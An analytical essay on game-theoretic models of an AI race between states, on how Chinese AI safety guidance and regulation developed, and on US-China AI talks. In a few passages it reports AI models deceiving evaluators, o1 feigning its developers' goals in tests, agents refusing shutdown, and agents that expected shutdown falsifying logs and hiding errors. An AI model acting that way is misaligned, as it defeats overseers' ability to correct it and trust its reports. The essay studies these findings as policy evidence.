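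### What a head start changes

Roussel and colleagues allow for luck and head starts, so a state that pauses against a racing rival sometimes wins. They derive two thresholds for each state. It should pause against a pausing rival if

C > (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1

and against a racing rival if

C > (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1

L is the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. B measures how much racing improves the odds and equals 0.15 ÷ σ. The constant e is about 2.718. The table applies these formulas with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the values from one of the paper's cases.

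| State | Pauses against a pausing rival if C exceeds | Pauses against a racing rival if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, with a gap of 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, with a gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The paper names four outcomes, three of which can occur between equal states. If C is below 1.6, both race, even if both know that racing may well end in ruin (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game (Trust). Above 8.9, each pauses without needing assurance about the other (Safe Harmony). Safe Harmony is possible even though a second racer adds no risk in this model, because a state that pauses alone still wins about 18 percent of the time, and wins safely. Its pause therefore makes ruin slightly less likely, which is sufficient reason to pause if ruin is bad enough.

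The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires one side to have a head start. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both sides make the same choice. It would still win 62 percent of the time if it paused while the laggard raced, so it can be careful and remain the likely winner. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause.

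This result is awkward for McGuire, who wants Washington to extend its lead until Beijing asks for limits. In the model, a longer lead makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard less ready, so American pressure would increase the fear Beijing needed before it would pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. Participants who were behind showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development, though participants also reacted to what their opponent had just done. McGuire could answer that he is counting on an agreement that takes away part of the leader's advantage, which the model omits. A mutual pause in the model leaves the leader with its 88 percent chance of winning, so a laggard has little reason to agree to one.

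Restraint becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller or the outcome is less certain. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds for equal states to about 0.8 and 2.2. The researchers interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but this doesn't match their formulas, in which somebody always builds it. That assumption matters for anyone who wants a lasting ban. If a ban would leave both states as they are now, and each government valued that at 0.8, racing against a pausing rival in the simpler example would stop being worthwhile at a C of about 0.33 instead of 2.33. A government that is content with the present is therefore much easier to persuade than one that thinks time favours its rivals.

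It is unclear how large C is in the minds of actual leaders. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes. This is evidence of growing concern, but most of it comes from Western countries, and President Trump has since rescinded the order. Polls of voters are also weak evidence of how a president or a general secretary compares ruin with defeat. The researchers do not claim that governments have already crossed the threshold. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plainer account of the argument, describes whether the conditions are currently met as "a separate question".

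### How much trust is enough

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued earlier that states face a trust game, starting from the premises of people who want to race. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. A rival's project would then threaten a state's survival, and the state might attack it before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a deadly threat to its maker if it escaped. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. The paper concludes that each state would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

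Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with a table of payoffs. Two states that cooperate get 10 each, and two that defect get 1 each. A state that defects alone gets 2 and its victim gets 0. (The printed table swaps those last two numbers, which contradicts the surrounding text.) They say that a state will cooperate if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same, and that the probability required falls as mutual cooperation becomes more valuable compared with mutual defection. With their numbers, the probability must be above one in nine. They infer that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

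The conclusion depends heavily on setting C at 10. In the simpler example, with a shared risk and W at 1, a government with a C of 3 would need to be 81 percent sure that its rival would pause. With a C of 5 it would need to be 52 percent sure, and with a C of 10, 27 percent. So fear can replace some of the trust a government needs, and extreme fear can replace most of it. But a moderately frightened government still needs to be quite confident in its rival. That confidence has to come from learning about the rival, through inspections, costly signals or a record of kept promises, rather than from learning more about AI.

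Whether both governments are afraid also matters. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that the two countries see the same benefits and risks. They find that when the perceived costs exceed the advantage of being first, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They expect incentives to favour acceleration until the countries design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise suggests that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

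Suppose instead that a persuader succeeds in Beijing and fails in Washington, so that C is 5 for Beijing and 1 for Washington. Washington races whatever Beijing does. If the risk is shared and Beijing knows how Washington thinks, Beijing races too, and the appeal has changed nothing. If the risks are separate, Beijing pauses, and the value of the situation to Washington rises from 0.08 to 0.70. A government that is not very afraid of AI would therefore gain a lot by frightening its rival, as sceptics in both capitals suspect. An appeal that convinces one government does little for mutual restraint until the other is convinced too and each has some way of knowing that the other is.

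### More fear or less enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the ancestor of these models, allows for a different remedy. In it, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. Each team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other.

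With two teams, a maximum capability of 1 and full enmity, the model gives a 50 percent chance of disaster if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If enmity is half as strong, the chance falls to zero, because letting the rival win is no longer bad enough to justify neglecting safety. In most cases, the model also gives a higher risk when more teams compete.

Full enmity in this model means that a rival's success is as bad as disaster. Roussel and colleagues' larger values of C are less of a departure from this model than their paper suggests. The choice depends on how much worse disaster is than a rival's success, relative to how much worse a rival's success is than one's own. An enmity of 0.3 makes that ratio 2.33, the same as the threshold in the simpler example. The newer model's main addition is an all-or-nothing choice between racing and pausing, which allows the same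 two states to settle into either mutual racing or mutual restraint.

Making a government less afraid of its rival's victory therefore has the same effect on its decision as making it more afraid of AI. If Beijing will not listen to warnings about superintelligence, Washington could get some of the same result by making an American victory less frightening, for example with a believable promise to share the benefits. That promise would have to overcome the same distrust as the warning, but it at least concerns something Washington controls.

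### When rivals can watch each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 67 percent when each team knows both teams' capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to drop its precautions. This seems to weaken the case for treaties that rely on inspection, and it was one reason Armstrong and colleagues thought secrecy might sometimes be safer.

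The result depends on each team choosing its safety level once, with no chance to react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study an indefinite race in which two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, advances at a steady pace. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster that depends on how far past it that firm is. If the risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and restraint can last, as in a trust game. The model describes profit-seeking firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

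In this model, if one firm pauses first, its rival may slow down too once it is in front, because it also wants to avoid disaster. Pausing first therefore doesn't necessarily mean losing. This undercuts the conclusion that racing against a racing rival is worthwhile at any C, which holds only if the rival can't change its mind. In the form of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits, while the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. This would be hard to defend in Washington, because an American president would have to explain why China was being allowed to catch up.

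Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem when the risk is high and firms can't monitor each other well. Each firm would stop if and only if the other did, but they end up in a war of attrition, in which both keep going in the hope that the other will give up first. Information about who has stopped therefore makes stopping possible. But an inspector who can confirm that a firm has stopped will probably also learn something about who is ahead, and Armstrong and colleagues say that information can be dangerous.

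Katzke and Futerman think that this problem is manageable for superintelligence. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, since its civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. But they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres visible to satellites, and to be easy to distinguish from civilian work. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or use much less computing power. The distinction may also be weaker than they hope, because the companies that say they are building superintelligence sell their models to ordinary customers, and satellite images don't show whether the chips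 in a data centre are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### Governments that don't fit the model

These models treat each state as a single person who knows the odds. Roussel and colleagues list this as a limitation and give American elections as an example. Katzke and Futerman's point about operators goes further, because it means a president could win the race and find that real power had passed to whoever ran the system. That should make winning less attractive to a careful head of government, so it is a good argument for persuaders. But the executives or officials who expect to run the system may find the race more attractive for the same reason, and they would probably be the ones advising the president.

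Leaders also have no agreed estimate of the risk to use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The first expects that whichever country gets superintelligence first will keep it under control and dominate the rest, which means a high W and a low risk. The second expects superintelligence to escape and wipe out or permanently disempower humanity, so winning is worth nothing. The third expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order, so neither W nor the risk is very large. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, is a clear statement of the first view.

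In the model, an appeal to national survival can also backfire. An official who thinks superintelligence is mostly hype might have W at 0.3 and C at 0.5. If he puts the risk at 15 percent, he would pause if his rival did. A persuader then convinces him that the system could be powerful enough to destroy his country. He raises C to 2, but he also wants the system more, so he raises W to 1. The value C must exceed for him to pause rises from 0 to 2.33, so he now prefers to race. He is four times as worried about catastrophe, but he has become more dangerous. To avoid this, a persuader has to argue that the system would be uncontrollable as well as powerful, so that the official's estimate of the risk rises too. If he put the risk at 20 percent, with W still at 1 and C at 2, he would be willing to pause.

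Some leaders would not regard extinction as worse than defeat. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will build, because a 10 percent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 percent chance. This is rational on its own terms, even though the government knows it is risking everyone's survival. If the risk of building stayed at 10 percent, the government would hold back only if it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below that. If the chance of a Chinese project stayed at 20 percent, more evidence about the dangers of AI would change the decision only if it raised the estimated risk of building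 above 20 percent.

An appeal to self-interest also leaves out part of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, competition for the prize, and the harm that a racer's risk does to others. An appeal to a government's own survival can make the prize less attractive, and perhaps make the government more patient, but it gives the government no reason to count the people of other countries, who would also die. A government that did count them would have a larger C and would need less trust in its rival before it held back, so a persuader who relies on self-interest alone gives up an argument that might have changed a close decision.

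## What moved Chinese official statements and regulation

Game theory can show how much a government would have to fear losing control of AI before it held back. The best public evidence of how much the Chinese government fears this is what its officials have said and what they have required of companies. Officials have talked about the danger since 2023, at first mostly to foreigners and later in guidance for Chinese companies. China's binding rules deal mainly with what chatbots tell people and how they affect users, especially children.

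### Content rules at home and warnings abroad

When the Cyberspace Administration of China finished its generative AI measures in 2023, it softened the April draft and exempted research on systems not offered to the public. Loss of control would probably begin in that kind of research. But the agency kept its controls on political speech. As Wang notes, providers and users must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that the authorities consider a threat to national security or social stability.

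Five days after the measures came out, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council of a different danger, that humans could lose control of AI. MIRI quotes him as saying that AI must not turn into a "runaway wild horse" and that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also asked countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur".

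Zhang's speech fits Musk's story better than the measures do, because it came about seven weeks after Musk's visit and dealt with loss of control. But the meeting was about AI and international peace and security, so any ambassador speaking there would have had to mention some risk. Zhang also had a Chinese source much more readily available than Musk, since Zeng Yi told the Security Council that same month that AI might cause human extinction.

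In October 2023 the foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, and the next month China signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit. By October 2024 Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI, according to Singer's *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024).

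At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious threat that people ignore. Because he described competition as the danger and rules made through the United Nations as the remedy, the speech seems to be weak evidence of Musk's influence, even though Ding reportedly met Musk in 2023.

These are all statements, the lowest of the four levels of seriousness, and they would serve Chinese diplomacy whether or not the speakers were worried about AI safety. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it has much to gain from moving decisions about AI to the UN, where the United States is one member among many.

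### AI safety in Party documents

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting on long-term economic and social policy. Singer reports that the meeting's decision called for oversight of AI safety and linked this directly to public and national security. A study guide that Xi and three senior advisers edited repeated the link to national security. MIRI's April 2026 memo quotes The Economist's observation that the decision listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters.

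Documents like these matter more than a speech in New York because officials throughout China have to study and act on them. But the Party's leaders did not specify which AI dangers they meant. The mention of biohazards and natural disasters suggests large accidents, while "public security" could just as easily mean fraud or unrest. China's 2025 national emergency plan also covers AI security incidents, in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. However, the plan is for officials and sets no rules for how developers build or test models.

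At the Politburo study session on 25 April 2025, Xi called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI would be safe, reliable and controllable. An official newspaper had used almost the same phrase in May 2023, and a foreign ministry spokesperson used it again in September 2026. The phrase is still too broad to show which danger worries the leadership.

On the day of that session, two government agencies issued a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November. It sets out how companies should filter training data and test a model before release, largely to keep the model from producing forbidden content. The agencies must have drafted it long before Xi spoke. Its English translators at CSET doubt that officials can enforce its stricter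 parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models often.

The political purpose of such tests became more widely known that December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing feared AI might threaten Communist Party rule. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* (2025), the concern was that chatbots' answers might "spur people to question party rule". Companies were already competing to satisfy the censors. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes a test in which researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ranked Chinese models by how ideologically correct their answers were. A model from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, came first.

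Chinese officials therefore accept the premise of Musk's warning, that AI could endanger the Party. But in their scenario, an obedient AI tells citizens something subversive, and the citizens, rather than the AI, remove the Party from power.

### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The clearest official language about loss of control comes from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Companies do not have to follow the frameworks.

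TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* included the extreme case of an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, according to the summary in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Official Chinese guidance therefore covered this risk well before the alarming American models of 2026.

In September 2025, TC260 released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, adding an appendix on trustworthy AI with loss of control at the top. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the drafters' call for a control system at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", the drafters suggested "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of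 Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the new version had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

Counting how often the phrase "loss of control" appears would be misleading, though, because it doesn't always mean the same thing. In the same framework, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons refers to the risk that terrorists might get hold of them, which is a form of misuse. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. In ordinary Chinese, according to the glossary, something is out of control when it stops working according to set rules or people's wishes, which could describe a chatbot whose output gets past censors.

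TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more explicit than the earlier versions. Its Chinese preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, through models that learn on their own and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will "exceed human prediction and control" (超出人类的预判和掌控), which is close to the warning that Gao Wen and his co-authors gave in 2021. The fifth of the document's governing principles includes "preventing loss of control", but the introduction to the principles calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务).

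Chinese drafters also list very different dangers together. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a Korean commentary, notes that they discuss real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down. Elsewhere they list information that threatens ideological security. They also count foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies, including American controls on chips, as an inherent safety risk of AI.

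Sheehan and Singer think TC260's frameworks are aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 launched the second version at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly, where China instead promoted a plan for spreading AI through the economy. The frameworks could also be read as diplomacy, since TC260 publishes each with an English translation, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that the series carries out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Parts of a framework can therefore become rules fairly quickly, though the parts on loss of control have not so far.

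### The rules of 2026

The Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies issued rules on humanlike AI services on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares them with the draft of December 2025. The final rules cover only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", which leaves out tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft had required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking of suicide. The final version only requires the company to intervene with some form of help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies were stricter about children, banning virtual partners and family members for minors and requiring parental consent for users under 14.

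Regulators had revised the generative AI measures in a similar way in 2023. Both times, they eased duties that companies would have struggled to meet and kept the rules that served their main concern, which was political content in 2023 and children in 2026. Neither set of rules deals with whether an advanced system would obey its operators.

The ethics review measures of 2 April 2026 go further into the laboratory. The industry ministry and nine other bodies now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they begin, and certain high-risk projects need a further expert review. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", and the ministries deleted that qualification. Officials can therefore reach research that the 2023 measures exempted. Whether reviewers will ask about loss of control may depend on supporting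 standards that two state institutes plan to write. (Zeng told Sanders's panel that ten ministries had issued the rules on humanlike services. Ten bodies issued the ethics measures, so he may have mixed up the two.)

The authorities have mostly given advice on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An agent called OpenClaw prompted a series of official warnings early in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" about OpenClaw that the agent could spread misinformation. TC260 then drafted a practice guide for installing and using such agents, and published a 90-page report that lists eleven threats and proposes eight standards. Most of the threats are practical, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. Concordia AI interprets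 the recommended limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms" as a sign of some concern about loss of control.

National law has changed little. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring. It creates no new duties for developers, according to AI Safety in China. Three groups of legal scholars have drafted a general AI law. The latest draft, from Nanjing University, would treat a system's capacity for "social mobilization" as one possible sign of high risk. Two articles in state media argued that it was too early for a general AI law or that a systematic one would be too rigid.

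None of these measures requires a developer to show that an advanced model or agent will stay under human control. That could change. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* reports that a new TC260 working group on AI security discussed two projects for mandatory standards at its first meeting.

| Date | Text | Level | Interest it mainly protects | Binds developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Generative AI measures | Rule | Party control of information; public order | Yes |
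| July 2023 | Zhang Jun's UN speech | Statement | Human control of AI | No |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision and study guide | Statement that calls for an institution | Public order; national security | No |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Statement | National security; "controllable" AI in general | No |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Guidance | All four, including human control | No |
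| In use by December 2025 | Political tests for chatbots | Rule | Party control of information | Yes |
| April 2026 | Ethics review measures | Rule | Depends on what reviewers ask | Yes |
| July 2026 | Rules on humanlike services | Rule | Public order, above all the welfare of children | Yes |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Guidance | All four, including human control | No |

### What developers must do and what they promise

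Before a Chinese company releases a chatbot to the public, it usually has to register the model and test its answers. It must also label AI-generated content, protect minors if it sells AI companions, and submit its research to an ethics committee for review. The state can block or punish companies that don't comply.

Chinese companies' work on extreme risks is still voluntary. They have signed the Seoul commitments and similar domestic pledges, but the Seoul commitments had produced few visible results by late 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a state think tank's safety tests that companies can choose to register for. Some developers have begun to do more. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, new limits on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and a safety department at ByteDance. A company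 could reverse any of these steps without breaking the law.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. If that is right, compulsion matters a great deal, because a warning that persuades a Chinese company's scientists may change little about its products, while a single binding test for loss of control could change what every company does. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing, which is plausible but also a convenient argument for lifting the restrictions.

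### Testing the explanations

Several things could have produced this record, and each would have left somewhat different traces.

| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign appeals | New domestic rules soon after a warning, about the danger in the warning | Statements followed some warnings; the main documents were already finished or well advanced |
| Domestic experts | Experts' ideas appear in their own papers first and in official texts later | True of the frameworks, but not of binding rules |
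| Existing censorship policy | Binding rules about content, whatever AI can do | True of the 2023 measures and the tests; doesn't explain the language on loss of control |
| New capabilities | Each document covers what AI has just learned to do | True of the frameworks and the warnings about agents |
| The wish to lead global governance | Louder warnings abroad than at home | True in 2023; much less so by 2026 |

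The foreign-appeal explanation got a second test in September 2026. TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September, while several American researchers and executives were warning publicly that AI was advancing too fast. The drafters can't have written it in response to a few days of news, because it is a bilingual document of about 130 pages on which many institutions worked, and TC260 publishes a new version every September. Someone who knew only the dates might still conclude that the Americans had persuaded Beijing, much as Musk did in 2023.

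On 15 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered questions about the Americans' remarks by calling for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He then cited the new framework, repeated Xi's wish for safe, reliable and controllable AI, and said the United Nations should play the main role. A foreign warning can therefore prompt a Chinese statement within days, though in this case the ministry restated existing policy.

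New capabilities explain the timing of the guidance better than any warning does. The second framework covered open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and models that reason step by step, because both had spread during the previous year. The third addressed agents and robots. An analyst on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a similar account in May 2026, attributing the Chinese government's growing concern "largely" to the development of the technology and partly to Chinese groups that had raised the issue. The analyst said the leaders had put AI safety on the agenda but "haven't made up their mind" about it.

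AI capabilities alone can't explain how officials reacted to them. ChatGPT and its Chinese imitators could have alarmed regulators for many reasons, but they focused first on political content because they had long policed it online. Experts seem to have had the most influence where the state asked for advice. Leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei helped with the second framework, and unsurprisingly their concerns appear in it. Legal scholars who proposed a binding AI law got much less of what they wanted. Geopolitechs suggests that academic debate has limited influence on policymaking.

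China's wish to lead global governance explains much about where its officials speak. In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan with detailed safety proposals and suggested a new world organisation for cooperation on AI, though *AI Safety in China* found it unclear how anyone would carry out the plan. The wish to lead does little to explain the agent guide and the ethics committees, because few foreigners will read about them.

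Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer another explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They argue that Chinese leaders loosen rules to promote growth when they think the country's technology and economy are behind, and tighten control when they feel more confident. This fits the softening of the 2023 draft, when Chinese companies were scrambling to catch up with ChatGPT. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 should have led to stricter rules. The guidance did become more demanding, but regulators still relaxed the rules on humanlike services for industry in 2026, so the evidence only partly supports the theory.

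These explanations mostly account for different parts of the record. Censorship policy shaped the binding rules, new technology set the timing of the guidance, experts supplied much of the guidance's language on loss of control, and diplomacy affected how prominently officials repeated that language abroad. Foreign appeals explain the least, since their clearest result was Guo's restatement of existing policy.

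By 2024 OpenAI had reported that its model o1 sometimes pretended during tests to share its developers' goals, and Singer used this result to argue for cooperation with China. Two years later, TC260's drafters were discussing models that deceive evaluators, a problem they may well have learned about partly from Western experiments. If so, foreigners influenced Chinese guidance by publishing results that Chinese scientists could check, rather than by telling the Party what was in its interest.

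### Whether concern for the regime helps or hinders

On the hopeful reading, the Party's fear for its own rule could lead it to work on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the fears behind the second framework as AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". A government with that fear would not have to adopt foreign values to act on it. Chinese officials also have much of what they would need to regulate the risk, since they already make companies test models before release and now require review of research projects. They would need new tests to check whether an agent resists being switched off, but few new powers.

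On the other reading, the Party's fear makes "safety" mean censorship. Wang argues that ideological control and regime security are core to what Beijing means by AI safety. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that political requirements are increasingly part of China's technical standards for generative AI. Companies will then spend their limited testing budgets on what officials check.

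The Asia Society found in July 2026 that Chinese regulators were still concentrating on content rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that artificial general intelligence might escape control, but gave the risk a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. That ranking is a sincere disagreement about probability, and evidence could change it. Censorship is therefore unlikely to be the only obstacle to rules on these risks, since officials who think the danger is remote would give it a low priority even if they had no interest in policing speech.

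TC260's guidance has become more specific about loss of control with each version, which fits the hopeful reading. But issuing guidance commits the state to little, and the drafters have to cover nearly every risk that anyone has raised. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the second version. Listing a danger there shows that officials consider it respectable enough to mention, which is much less than giving it priority over growth.

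Chinese researchers have produced evidence that could help distinguish controlling AI from censoring it. A team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company, tested ten leading models as agents on tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Concordia AI reports that eight of the ten misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. Some agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid their errors. Others broke rules out of loyalty to whoever they were serving. Testing a model's answers to political questions would detect neither problem, and the second should worry a government that thinks an AI is safe as long as it is loyal.

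## What official talks between the United States and China have produced

Beijing can, on its own, make Chinese companies test whether their agents obey a shutdown order, but it is much less likely to hold back a capability unless Washington does the same, which would require an agreement. The two governments have talked about AI since May 2024, with a long interruption. They have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents and to keep discussing the risks, and an American official says they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to limit what either country builds.

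### Geneva and Lima

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi met in San Francisco. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The talks produced no joint statement, project or set of rules.

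At the talks, the Americans wanted to discuss AI safety and misuse, including misuse by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, including the chip controls. Sullivan recalled that the Chinese side found talk of runaway AI abstract. Each side heard the other's concerns, but neither made concessions.

The choice of delegates may explain part of this. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought senior officials who worked on AI safety. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies. In the view of Geopolitechs, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had with earlier climate talks. If so, Geneva was a poor test of whether an argument about loss of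 control could persuade China.

The two sides also disagreed about who should make rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The Americans did not endorse that, and preferred to talk about building "global consensus" rather than about rules or standards.

Biden and Xi issued a long-negotiated statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024, at their last meeting while both were president. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons. They agreed on a limit, but it is an easy one to keep, since a leader who values his own power has no obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war.

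### The freeze and the Beijing summit

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Washington showed little interest in continuing the safety talks, and the two governments argued about chips and computing power instead. This lasted until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI.

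The White House had not yet announced any such dialogue, but Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both discussed the subject in television interviews, which Geopolitechs reproduces. When a Fox News presenter asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails so that AI "does not go crazy", Trump said that they had talked about it, but that guardrails were a little hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". Bessent, by contrast, told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

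Beijing had announced a dialogue, Bessent wanted protection against misuse, and Trump was unsure whether guardrails made sense between competitors. Of the three, only Trump had been asked about something like loss of control, and he answered by talking about the AI race.

### The September dialogue and the incident channel

According to 华侨网's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026), Reuters reported on 4 September that the two governments were preparing talks on AI safety risks for the middle of the month. These would be the first formal talks devoted to AI in Trump's second term. Three days later, when a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning to confirm this, she said only that the two sides were in communication about AI.

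Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade between the two countries, led the AI talks in the days before Xi arrived in Washington. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on trade. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports Bessent's assessment.

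Trump and Xi then approved a channel at the White House for telling each other about AI incidents. They also approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House statement reported in *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

The two governments' accounts of the September summit nearly match. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares them and finds one difference in wording. The Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI", while the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use that term instead. Chinese state media have not adopted it. Xinhua's Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting in November used "artificial intelligence" (人工智能) when reporting Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" (超级智能) only when paraphrasing Trump.

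The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue," is not evidence that anyone discussed prohibiting the systems Tegmark wants to ban.

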